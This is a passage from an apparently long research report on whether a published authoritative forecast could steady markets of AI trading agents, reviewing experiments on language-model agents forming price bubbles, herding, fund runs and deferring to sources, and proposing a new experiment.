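None of these experiments included AI agents, so whether the results apply to them depends on how well they fit the model's assumptions.

An AI agent without a human taste for conformity still has a reason to match other agents when they affect the result of its task. An agent that will sell a share next week has to predict what others will pay for it, so its r is high. An agent that estimates what a share's dividends will be worth to a pension fund over thirty years has an r close to zero, and should give a published forecast only the weight that the forecast's accuracy justifies. Developers therefore influence r when they choose what to reward. Two agents built on the same language model could respond very differently to the same forecast if one were rewarded for predicting prices and the other for judging value.

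The limits that protected people in the laboratory may be weaker in AI agents. An agent can read every announcement, so it is less likely to overlook one. If it also reasons further about other agents than a student does, it will come closer to the equilibrium, where a weak forecast does the most harm. More capable agents could therefore be less accurate as a group. This is only a prediction from the model, and it assumes the agents expect one another to reason equally far.

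The assumption that agents have private information is more doubtful. Morris and Shin show that if agents have none, a more precise public forecast always makes them more accurate. But agents can get private information from their users as well as from their models, so even copies of one language model that read the same news may have some. A retailer's agent sees the retailer's sales, and a bank's agent sees its customers' withdrawals. A market in which every agent runs on the same language model could therefore still contain a great deal of private information, and heavy reliance on a published forecast would keep that information out of prices.

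Agents with identical information can rely too much on a public forecast if they don't know that their information is identical. Suppose that all of them hold the same estimate, with a precision of 8, and see a published forecast with a precision of 0.5. If they know that their estimates are the same, they don't need the forecast to match one another. They give it a weight of 6%, and their mean squared error is 0.118. If each agent wrongly believes that the others' estimates are independent of its own, it moves towards the forecast to match them, even though they already agree. It gives the forecast a weight of 20%, and the error rises to 0.16.

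A public AI model might also make the same errors as the agents that consult it, because they learned from much of the same text. The problem is similar to that of the central bank whose source reflected the conventional wisdom. In such a market, a less accurate forecast based on independent data could be more useful than a more accurate one based on what the agents already believe. How similar AI models' errors are has to be measured.

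Svensson argues that the official forecaster will be better informed because the central bank has a larger staff and better data. This argument is also less secure in systems of AI agents, which could narrow the staffing advantage. If research becomes cheap, private estimates will become more precise, and a published forecast will have to be more precise too to help.

Agents should also be less likely to give up research when it is cheap. In Middeldorp and Rosenkranz's market, traders stopped buying private information when it was no longer worth the price, and a lower price would probably have kept more of them informed. But for many AI agents, the developer makes this choice. A developer who finds that an agent performs almost as well by reading the official forecast may remove the research step to save computing costs, and every copy of the agent will then stop doing research at the same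 time.

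## How AI agents form expectations in experimental markets

A published forecast can stabilize a market only if the market would otherwise be unstable. Experiments with AI agents have produced mixed results on whether it would be. Some language models price a share correctly in every run, others push its price to fifteen times its value, and a market that mixes the two kinds can produce either result. None of these experiments included an official forecaster, but several show how agents behave when they already know what an asset is worth, which is the first thing such a forecaster might tell them.

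### Fifteen models in the six-agent market

The most direct evidence comes from the share market with a fundamental value of 60, which Hommes and colleagues first ran with people. Saxena and colleagues gave almost the same instructions to 15 language models. In the first set of runs, six copies of one model forecast the price for 50 rounds. Each copy could see past prices, its own past forecasts and its earnings. A run counted as a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds in a row.

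| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 | 430 | 913 |
| OLMO-Think (Ai2) | 17 | 17 | 425 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 | 20 | 255 | 919 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 | 145 | 810 |
| People | 6 | 5 | 204 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 15 | 6 | 187 | 428 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 6 each | 0 | 60 | 60 |
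| Seven other models | 6–20 each | 0 | 58–76 | 61–95 |

Three models kept the price at or very near 60, and Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 in every round. The seven other models that produced no bubbles were less accurate, and at least 79% of each model's agents made forecasts with a statistically detectable bias.

Qwen3-14B came closest to people in the size and frequency of its bubbles, but not in their shape. Its bubbles peaked after about 7 rounds, compared with 16 for people, and took almost 9 more rounds to lose half their height, compared with 3 for people.

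To produce such bubbles and carry the price to 900, agents have to project rises that keep growing, which goes beyond ordinary trend-following. Suppose instead that all six agents expect the price to rise by a constant 5 per round. They don't yet know the current price when they forecast the next one, so they add 10 to the last price they have seen. If that was 155, they forecast 165, and the pricing rule gives a current price of 168 / 1.05 = 160, a rise of 5 as expected. From any higher starting price, the rise is smaller than 5, and the trend fades.

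The agents' written explanations fit this arithmetic. In markets with bubbles, agents more often projected accelerating trends and seldom mentioned the share's fundamental value. Saxena and colleagues also tested the cause directly by switching off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When a prompt told the agents to look for accelerating trends, with reasoning still off, bubbles returned in 52% of another 40 runs.

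More reasoning therefore made this model's markets less stable. Saxena and colleagues conclude that bubbles come mainly from moderately capable models, which can project an accelerating trend but don't rely on the share's value. The exception is o3, which formed a bubble every time even though they class it as a frontier or near-frontier model.

Some of the models may have been trained on descriptions of the original experiment. When asked, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could all name it. Simple copying can't explain the forecasts of 60, because the people in that experiment produced bubbles. But knowledge of the experiment may have influenced o3, whose explanations often referred to laboratory markets.

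### Six different models in one market

Copies of a single model nearly always produced the same kind of market, whether stable or unstable. Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models: two that had always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that had avoided them despite biased forecasts (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that had stayed near 60 (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash). Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs:

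| What happened | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| No bubble, steady price | 15 |
| No bubble, some volatility | 9 |
| Bubble, with the volatility in the first half | 15 |
| Bubble after a fairly calm first half | 6 |
| Bubble, with volatility in both halves | 5 |

The runs differed only through random variation in the models' answers. Reducing that randomness did not make the outcome consistent. Bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at the lowest setting and 7 of 17 at a middle one.

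A forecaster would find this market hard to predict. In six runs, a bubble followed 25 fairly calm rounds, so a calm record did not prove that the agents could do without an anchor. Knowing which models were in the market would not have been enough to predict prices either. If a forecaster had published 60 as the future price and the agents had ignored it, the forecast would have been about right in 15 runs and badly wrong in 26.

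This is one mixture of six models, and other mixtures may behave differently. When five of the six agents were copies of Qwen3-14B, every run produced a bubble.

### Why agents stopped forecasting 60

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could work out that the share was worth 60, but they did not always forecast that value in the mixed market. If both had, the price could not have passed roughly 655, even with the other four agents forecasting the cap of 1,000, yet prices went well above that.

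Saxena and colleagues examined the change by placing one of these two models at a time among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models first forecast 60, then switched to trend-following after seeing the prices and their own earnings.

The reward rule explains why, as it did for the lone agent that followed the regulator. If the other five agents forecast 69, the price is about 67. That is less than 12% too high, but an agent that keeps forecasting 60 earns nothing.

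GPT-5 Mini first based its forecasts on both the fundamental value and the trend, and only later stopped using the fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to base its forecasts on what it predicted the other agents would forecast.

| Sixth agent | Its earnings per round | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B agent | Rounds for the bubble to peak | Rounds to lose half its height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
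| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 Mini's caution slowed the bubble, but it earned less than the agents around it. Gemini-3-Flash earned more than they did and made the bubble sharper. A fund that chose between the two on past earnings would pick the one that made the market less stable. (Gemini-3-Flash may have had an advantage, because its explanations sometimes referred to the pricing rule, which was not in its instructions.)

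These agents may already have the information about value that an authoritative forecaster would announce. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could calculate the share's value of 60 without help, but they abandoned that number because the other agents were forecasting something else. Announcing that the share is worth 60 would have given them no new information about it. The announcement could have helped only by changing the other agents' forecasts, or by convincing these two that those forecasts were about to change. This is an inference, since nobody made an announcement in these markets.

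### Giving every agent the correct value

Such an announcement might help the Qwen3-14B agents more, because agents in markets with bubbles seldom mentioned the share's value. Ouyang and Sui (2026) came close to testing whether stating the value helps in *Dissecting AI Trading*. Their share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, cash earned 5% per round, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 after 20 rounds. The share was therefore always worth the average dividend divided by the interest rate, 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, and every agent's instructions contained this calculation and its result.

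These agents placed buy and sell orders as well as forecasting prices. Each started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and none could borrow. In the basic version, 20 copies of one model traded with one another. Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models, and the table shows the typical distance between the price and 14 for nine of them (the square root of the mean squared error):

| Model | Typical distance from 14 |
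| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | less than 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

Being given the exact value was not enough for several models. The average price across all models rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back.

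The agents' forecasts followed recent prices. After a 10% rise in the latest round, agents expected the price to gain about 4 to 6 percentage points more over the next ten rounds than they otherwise would have, although the share's value had not changed. Expecting a further rise is correct if other agents will push the price higher, as it was for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash among the trend-followers.

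Ouyang and Sui also had a language model score the agents' private notes for twenty kinds of reasoning about bubbles. When the price was above 14, agents more often acknowledged that the share was overpriced and planned to sell it to someone else later. These agents knew the share's value but were betting on one another's behaviour.

What did help was telling agents to use the value. Ouyang and Sui wrote twenty prompts, each of which discouraged one kind of reasoning, and gave one prompt at a time to every agent in a market. The paper does not label the units of the results, but they appear to be average prices:

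| Prompt given to all agents | Average price |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.96 |
| Against herding | 16.46 |
| Against chasing momentum | 15.44 |
| Against extrapolating past prices | 14.73 |

On this reading, the prompt against extrapolation removed about three quarters of the overpricing. All twenty prompts lowered the figure, nine of them significantly. Other prompts, which encouraged trend-chasing or talk of a "new era", raised it to more than 22.

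Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such prompts in commercial trading agents. These prompts would be instructions rather than forecasts, and only a regulator with power over the agents' developers could require them. The experiment also doesn't show whether agents would respond as well to a public statement they were free to ignore.

If a public forecast changed agents' expectations, it might have a large effect on trading. Ouyang and Sui found that agents traded closely in line with their own forecasts, whereas earlier research on human investors found only a weak link between the returns people expect and the shares they hold. People have to find time to trade, but an agent writes its forecast and its order in the same response, so the forecast can shape the order immediately.

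### Following the crowd and following the trend

In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the prompt against herding made little difference, while the prompt against extrapolation made a large one. Herding in the strict sense requires agents to set aside private information, whereas extrapolation requires only past prices. The agents in Saxena and colleagues' market had no private information, so they could not herd in this sense.

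In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) studied herding in this strict sense by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models in place of the professionals. Eight traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader privately receives a signal of good or bad news that is right 70% of the time. One trader at a time buys, sells or passes at a price set by a computer, and the others see the trade but not the signal behind it. A buyer's profit is the asset's final value minus the price.

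In the first version, the computer assumes that every trade reflects a signal. Two purchases in a row raise the price from 50 to 70 and then to about 84. The next trader should value the asset at 93 with a good signal and 70 with a bad one, so it should buy in the first case and sell in the second. The price already includes what the earlier traders knew, so following the crowd brings no gain.

In the second version, the computer adjusts the price slowly because it is set up to treat traders as probably uninformed. Two purchases raise the price only to about 58. A trader with a bad signal should still value the asset at about 69, so it is now rational to herd, that is, to ignore the signal and buy.

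Traders stated in advance what they would do with each signal, which shows whether the signal mattered to them:

| Decision | People, first version | AI agents, first version | People, second version | AI agents, second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, pass on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
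| Pass whatever the signal | 12% | less than 1% | 17% | 0% |

The AI agents relied on their own information much more than the professionals did, and they never herded. When they ignored that information in the first version, they always traded against the crowd.

Their independence came partly from a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, agents valued the asset at 70 or 30 based on the signal alone and ignored the earlier trades. One agent with a bad signal bought at a price of 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, although four of the six earlier traders had sold. In the second version, herding was the best choice in 37% of decisions, but the agents did not herd in any of them.

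Hansen and Lee then added a message telling agents when theory favoured herding. In the second version, agents now herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was the best choice in 82%. In a third version, with a fixed price, they herded optimally in 44% of decisions, out of a possible 51%. The message changed the agents' behaviour, but many still followed their own signals.

These results are evidence against the overreliance on public information that Morris and Shin's model predicts. If AI agents treated an official forecast the way they treated the record of earlier trades, they would give it too little weight. But they may well take a forecast more seriously, because it is an explicit number from a named source, while a trade is only indirect evidence of what someone knows.

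The form of a message can also affect how agents trade. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, even though its instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

### When investors can run on a fund

In Hansen and Lee's market, an agent's profit does not depend on what others do after it trades. It does in a run, where each investor wants to leave if enough of the others are leaving. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, tested AI agents in this situation. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can either redeem their share for 1 now or stay. If W others redeem, an investor who stays receives

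2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. The factor of 1.25 means the fund must sell 1.25 worth of assets to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else redeems, exactly 1 when 20 others do, and 0.79 when all 29 do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria at this θ, and at any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range investors should always redeem, and above it they should always stay.

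Anand and colleagues compared Q-learners with 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1-0528. Q-learners are simple programs that learn from rewards by trial and error, in this case over 500,000 rounds. The language models each decided once, after reading a description of the fund. Both kinds of agent redeemed when θ was low and stayed when it was high. In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched together at a θ of about 0.56. Some of the language models redeemed in that range and others stayed, even though they had identical instructions and a randomness setting of zero.

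The language models correctly identified how many redemptions would make staying a bad choice, but they differed in what they assumed about the other investors. Some expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all, others expected everyone to play safe, and some assumed that each investor was equally likely to do either. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to the lack of a "shared focal point".

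When θ became the probability that the fund would pay anything, the Q-learners redeemed far too often, even where staying was clearly better on average. Each default taught them to avoid staying, so they stayed less often and had less chance to learn their mistake. The language models calculated the average return and behaved much as before.

Anand and colleagues varied what investors knew but did not test a public forecast. Investors either all knew θ exactly or each had a private estimate within 0.01 or 0.05 of it. Surprisingly, the language models coordinated better with the private estimates. They identified the game as a standard problem in game theory and all assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold. Their choices closely matched the theoretical prediction.

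Publishing accurate facts about a fund might therefore leave AI investors unsure about one another. A forecast of how many investors will redeem would address that uncertainty more directly. The middle range, where agents cannot tell what others will do, is also where random announcements influenced human depositors in Arifovic and Jiang's experiment. However, the comparison between private estimates and a known θ is weakened by a difference in the prompts. The prompt with private estimates described how the other investors got theirs, but the prompt with a known θ omitted that the others knew it too. Including that fact might have helped the agents coordinate.

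### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments reward agents for different things. In Morris and Shin's model, r is the weight an agent puts on matching other agents. Hansen and Lee's agents earned money by judging an asset's final value, so their r was zero. Saxena and colleagues' agents had to predict the price, and their r was about 0.95.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never herded in Hansen and Lee's market, but in Ouyang and Sui's market, copies of these models traded a share worth 14 at prices typically 4 or 5 away from that value. A finding that AI agents herd less than people is therefore poor evidence that they will not produce bubbles.

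The experiments also define "bubble" differently. Ouyang and Sui apply the word to any price above 14, while Saxena and colleagues require a price above five times the share's value. Even the worst of Ouyang and Sui's markets would probably not have met the stricter standard. Their agents had limited cash, and a guaranteed buyback at 14 gave speculation a fixed end. Saxena and colleagues' agents only made forecasts, so they could not run out of money.

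The choice of model matters at least as much as the task. Hansen and Lee describe a 2025 experiment in which Henning and colleagues found that AI traders tended to price assets near their fundamental values. From this and their own results, Hansen and Lee conclude that AI could make bubbles less likely. Ouyang and Sui adapted the same kind of market and found that the result depended on the model. The typical pricing error fell from 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B to 0.2 with Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same size, so tests on one version are evidently a poor guide to how the next will behave.

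Results also vary when markets mix different models. Saxena and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found stability partly because their agents were too alike. In Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets, the more accurate model sometimes reduced mispricing, as when DeepSeek V3 traded with GPT-4o Mini, but other pairs did about as badly as the worse model alone. Testing each model only among its own copies would not have revealed these effects or the switch to trend-following by GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

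By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all replaced their models used in these experiments with newer generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 were already old when the papers that tested them appeared. Newer models may well calculate fundamental values more reliably, as the strongest models in Saxena and colleagues' markets did. But they may also be better at predicting other agents, and Gemini-3-Flash made a bubble worse by doing this. Small, cheap models may also stay in use, and even if only some agents in a market follow trends, the others have a reason to join them.

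Central banks have begun their own tests with Project Logos, the simulated market of AI portfolio managers. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the notice that announced it on 4 June, names Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank of England as partners. It describes a plan and reports no findings. Such a simulation could include a published forecast to test directly whether agents that know an asset's value also need to be told what the others expect.

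## How many AI agents would have to follow the forecast

If a regulator published the share's value in the six-agent market, some agents might adopt it while others kept following the trend. The experiment's pricing rule lets us calculate how many agents would have to adopt the published value to steady the price. The calculation below is illustrative and does not come from a published study.

### The share of followers that steadies the price

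Let w be the share of agents that always forecast the published value, V. The others take the last price they have seen and add g times the last price change. Agents forecast the next round's price before they know the current one, so each price depends on the two before it:

average forecast = wV + (1 − w) × [p(t−1) + g × (p(t−1) − p(t−2))]
p(t) = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Suppose that V is 60, the correct value, and let x be the price's distance from 60. The constants cancel, which leaves

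x(t) = a × [(1 + g) × x(t−1) − g × x(t−2)], where a = (1 − w) / 1.05

To find out whether this distance shrinks, look for paths on which it changes by the same factor, m, in every round. Putting m², m and 1 in place of the three distances gives

m² − a(1 + g)m + ag = 0

The two solutions multiply to ag. If they are ordinary numbers, both are positive, and both are on the same side of 1, because the left-hand side equals 1 − a when m is 1, and 1 − a is positive. They are therefore both below 1 exactly when ag is below 1. If they are complex numbers, the price swings around 60, and the swings change by a factor of √(ag) per round. In both cases the market settles only if ag is below 1, which means

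(1 − w) × g < 1.05

With g at 1.3, one follower among six is too few and two are enough. The table shows what happens after the price jumps from 60 to 70:

| Followers among six | (1 − w) × g | Change in the swings per round | First peak | Next low | Next peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.30 | +11% | 216 | below zero | – |
| 1 | 1.08 | +2% | 83 | 34 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −9% | 75 | 51 | 66 |
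| 3 | 0.65 | −21% | 71 | 56 | 62 |

(A real price would stop at zero, but the formula has no floor.)

The number of agents needed depends heavily on g. An agent that expects the last rise to repeat in both of the next two rounds has a g of 2, so a g of 1.3 describes a fairly cautious trend-follower. The market needs three agents to follow the forecast if g is 2, four if g is 3 and five if g is 4.

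Experiments suggest very different values of g. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, a 10% rise in the last round increased agents' forecasts of the coming price by only 1 to 2%, which implies a g of 0.1 to 0.2. A market like that would settle without any followers, although this average covers fourteen models, some of which priced the share almost perfectly. At the other extreme, six agents with a g of 2 would push the price from 65 to nearly 790 in seven rounds, about as fast as the bubbles that Saxena and colleagues observed with Qwen3-14B. (Unlike agents who always expect the same rise, these agents expect more after each larger one.)

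### What an error in the forecast would cost

Once the price has settled, trend-followers see no change and forecast the latest price. With the same p on both sides, the pricing rule becomes

1.05p = wV + (1 − w)p + 3
(0.05 + w)p = wV + 0.05 × 60

The settled price is thus a weighted average of the published value, with weight w, and the true value, with a weight of only 0.05. If the published value is wrong by e, then

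error in the settled price = e × w / (0.05 + w)

A 10-point error in the forecast moves the price by 8.7 points when two of the six agents follow the forecast, and by 9.5 points when all six do. Trend-followers don't resist a wrong price once it stops changing, so only the interest rate pulls the price towards 60, and it does so weakly. The same feedback that lets a minority steady the market also passes the minority's error into the price. In a larger market, one follower in twenty would be enough to pass on half of the error, provided the price settled.

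The two followers would see little sign of the mistake. Their forecasts would miss by 1.3 points, so they would lose about 45 of a possible 1,300 points per round.

An agent that works out the value of 60 for itself steadies the price as much as a follower does, but it doesn't copy the forecaster's error. If one of the two followers were such an agent, the swings would die out just as quickly, and the 10-point error would move the price by only 4.3 points. A regulator should therefore want some agents to reach its number independently.

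### Why an early forecast has a better chance

The calculation treats w as fixed, but agents can stop following. In the experiment an agent earns nothing if it misses by more than 7 points. If the published value is 60 and the other agents forecast F, the price is

60 + (1 − w) × (F − 60) / 1.05

A follower earns something only if this price is less than 7 points from 60:

| What the other agents forecast | Followers needed for following to pay anything |
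| --- | --- |
| 65 | 1 |
| 70 | 2 |
| 80 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 105 or more | 6 |

Before a bubble starts, an agent can profit from following the forecast even if nobody else does. Once the others expect 105, all six have to switch at the same time. Followers may also give up, as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash did with their own forecasts of 60, and each one that does raises the price and makes following less profitable for the rest.

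Agents may keep following a forecast that steadies the market early. In the two-follower market above, over the eleven rounds starting with the second round after the jump, each follower earns about 5,500 points and each trend-follower about 5,000, so neither group has much reason to switch.

The best time to publish a forecast may be before the first trade. Saxena and colleagues' agents had to forecast the first two prices with no history, knowing only that the price would probably be between 0 and 100. They would have had no price trend to weigh against a published forecast of 60.

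### Whether language models defer to official sources

Agents might follow a forecast because they trust its source or because they expect others to follow it. Most relevant experiments measure something like trust by asking one model at a time to choose between conflicting claims. None involves a market, so their percentages are not estimates of w.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered. When nine "experts" all gave the wrong answer, the models agreed with them 37% of the time on reading comprehension, 39% on reasoning and 64% on moral judgments. When the same answers were attributed to nine "other LLMs", the figures were 16%, 16% and 39%. The gap between experts and LLMs is due to the label alone. The models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, including about a tenth of those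 on reading comprehension.

The models changed fewer answers when the advice conflicted. When one expert and one LLM disagreed, the models changed only 7 to 13% of their answers, though 81 to 95% of those changes were towards the expert. An official forecast that contradicts other forecasts might therefore persuade few agents, even if nearly all those that change their minds adopt it.

Government sources seem to have a similar advantage. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when a table from one social media user appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, even though the repetition added no evidence. Instructing the models to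 consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it.

This weakness could matter in a bubble, where an agent might read the official value once but see high prices in every round. If repeated prices affect a model as repeated claims do, the forecaster would have to repeat the official value too. This is an inference, and the comparison may not hold, because prices in a bubble are also real evidence about what other agents will pay.

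Different models may well choose the same source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models choose between news stories, research papers or products that were identical except for the named source. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect. A market with many different models could therefore have a high w.

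Khan and colleagues also found that these preferences depend on the subject. Models chose a leading medical journal 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers, so agents might follow a central bank on inflation but ignore it on share prices. The preferences also depend on how the source is identified. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in only 53% when given its social media handle. The model did not reliably connect the two, and Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such gaps.

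How agents learn about a public AI model might determine whether it attracts more followers than a regulator's staff. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms from 1 to 100. Every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models then saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, with the outcomes, and bet on which would do better next. One forecaster had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. The models should therefore have bet on the algorithm half the time, but in two of the six tasks they did so about 70% of the time. These results are mainly from models available in mid-2024, but they show that an agent's stated trust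 is a poor predictor of whom it will follow.

Models can also overreact to advice. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that received advice against its first answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, given how accurate the advice was. Advice that supported the answer changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount. The model could not see its first answer in this comparison, which removed its tendency to defend a visible answer. Agents in Saxena and colleagues' market could see their last two forecasts, so an official forecast might influence them less.

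Results from financial experiments conflict in the same way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their instructions. It contrasts this with Hansen and Lee's experiment, in which agents relied mostly on their own information. The survey concludes that nobody has tested which behaviour would dominate in live markets. Telling agents when to follow others is only a partial solution. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that Hansen and Lee's agents, once told this, also followed the crowd more often when doing so was unprofitable.

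### Own news and news about the whole economy

An official forecast also has to compete with what an agent knows about its own household or firm. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, told three language models to act as a 35-year-old managing a household's finances or as the head of a company. Each began with an expected growth rate of 3% for its income or profit. It then received one piece of news about itself and one about national economic growth (GDP), each a rise or fall of 5%, and updated its forecast. From 720 trials, Wang and Liu estimated how far each piece of news moved the forecast per percentage point:

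| Model | Household: own income | Household: GDP | Company: own results | Company: GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Agents gave more weight to news about themselves than to GDP news in every case, although the difference for DeepSeek's households is too small to be meaningful. This is weak evidence that agents would neglect an official forecast, because someone predicting their own income should pay more attention to their own pay than to GDP, and the GDP news was not attributed to a forecaster. The results do show that economy-wide news has a large effect even on agents with more relevant information.

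Wang and Liu also showed that developers can change these weights. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples in which GDP news had a weight of 0.2. The model's weight on GDP news fell from 0.62 to 0.22 for households and from 0.80 to 0.30 for companies. Developers could presumably train agents this way to follow official forecasts more closely, so w may depend as much on a few developers' training choices as on the forecaster's reputation.

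*Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents* (Lin, Sun and Yan, 2025) used simulated populations to recreate three surveys of households and experts, including one that gave people information about house prices. The agents' answers had a similar distribution to people's but varied less. If real agents' answers also vary this little, the share that follows the forecast, w, might jump from nearly none to nearly all instead of rising gradually.

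*Interpreting the Interpreter* (Collodel, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate 30 traders with different biases and styles. The simulated traders read transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences and forecast interest rates. The more they disagreed, the more market rates tended to move the next day, with a correlation of about 0.5. A central bank could use such a simulation to find unclear wording before it speaks. But Collodel instructed the model to make the traders different, and their forecasts had no effect on the rates, so the result doesn't show how many independent agents would adopt a central bank's forecast.

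### Whether agents can coordinate without a forecast

A forecaster would have less to add if agents could coordinate by themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in games played once, without communication. Each copy knew the others were copies of itself. Pairs usually did better than the standard game-theory prediction, especially when they had to choose the same action. In larger teams with three possible actions, most models did worse than that prediction. A public forecast might therefore be more useful in a market than experiments with pairs suggest.

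Economists study this problem with global games, in which each player has a slightly different private estimate of the facts and must guess what others will do. Anand and colleagues' fund experiment was a global game when investors had private estimates. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) comes closer to including a public forecast. Its agents choose between a safe action and one that earns a reward only if enough others join in, and they can read public reports of earlier choices. However, those reports describe what individual agents did, while an official forecast would tell all of them at once what to expect.

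### The experiment that is missing

No known study has given a published forecast to a market of AI agents and measured whether they follow it. Researchers could start with Saxena and colleagues' market, because its prompts already exist and its bubbles are well documented. They could test three groups of six agents each: copies of Qwen3-14B, Saxena and colleagues' six-model mixture, and a mixture of current models.

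Some models recognised the original experiment, so the researchers should change its numbers. If the average dividend were 3.4 instead of 3, the share would be worth 68, and an agent that forecast 60 from memory would give itself away. Each group would then play under five conditions:

| Forecast of the price | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| None | Measures how often bubbles form without help |
| 68, in a private message to each agent | Tests whether agents lack only the number |
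| 68, announced to all | Tests whether it helps to know that others have it |
| 78, announced to all | Measures how much of a small error reaches the price |
| 128, announced to all | Tests whether agents abandon a large error |

In every condition with a forecast, the message should name the same source and use the same words, apart from the number and the statement that everyone has received it. Measuring how many agents follow also requires the wrong forecasts, because an agent that forecasts 68 may have calculated it, but an agent that keeps forecasting 78 has almost certainly copied it.

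The forecast of 128 would also test two opposite predictions about whether agents keep following a wrong forecast. If only two agents followed it, they would miss by about 8 points, earn nothing and probably stop. If all six followed it, they would miss by about 3 points and lose only a sixth of their pay, so the error could last.

To test the effect of timing separately, half of the announcements would come before the first round and half when the price first passed 120. Runs with late announcements should be compared only with runs that passed 120 without an announcement, because a market that never reaches 120 is calmer from the start.

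For the six-model mixture, about 55 runs per condition would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the earlier bubble rate, from 52% to 26%, at the usual 5% level. In every round, the researchers should record:

- the share of forecasts within one point of the published number, which estimates w
- how strongly the other agents extrapolate, which estimates g
- the gap between the price and 68
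- how many of the others each agent thinks will use the number, asked after it has made its forecast (and in separate runs, in case the question changes later behaviour)

Further runs could replace one to five agents with a program that always forecasts the published number. These runs would test the formula for how many followers are needed, without depending on whether agents choose to follow the announcement. If the formula predicted that two programmed followers would steady a market and they did not, the trend-followers would not be behaving as the model assumes.

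If the public announcement prevented more bubbles than the private message, agents would be using the forecast to coordinate, and an authoritative forecaster would provide a benefit beyond informing each agent. If both worked equally well, developers could get the same benefit by putting the share's value in each agent's instructions. If agents followed a forecast of 78 as readily as one of 68, relying on the forecaster to steady the market would make an inaccurate forecast the main risk.

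## How a shared forecast can make agents fail together

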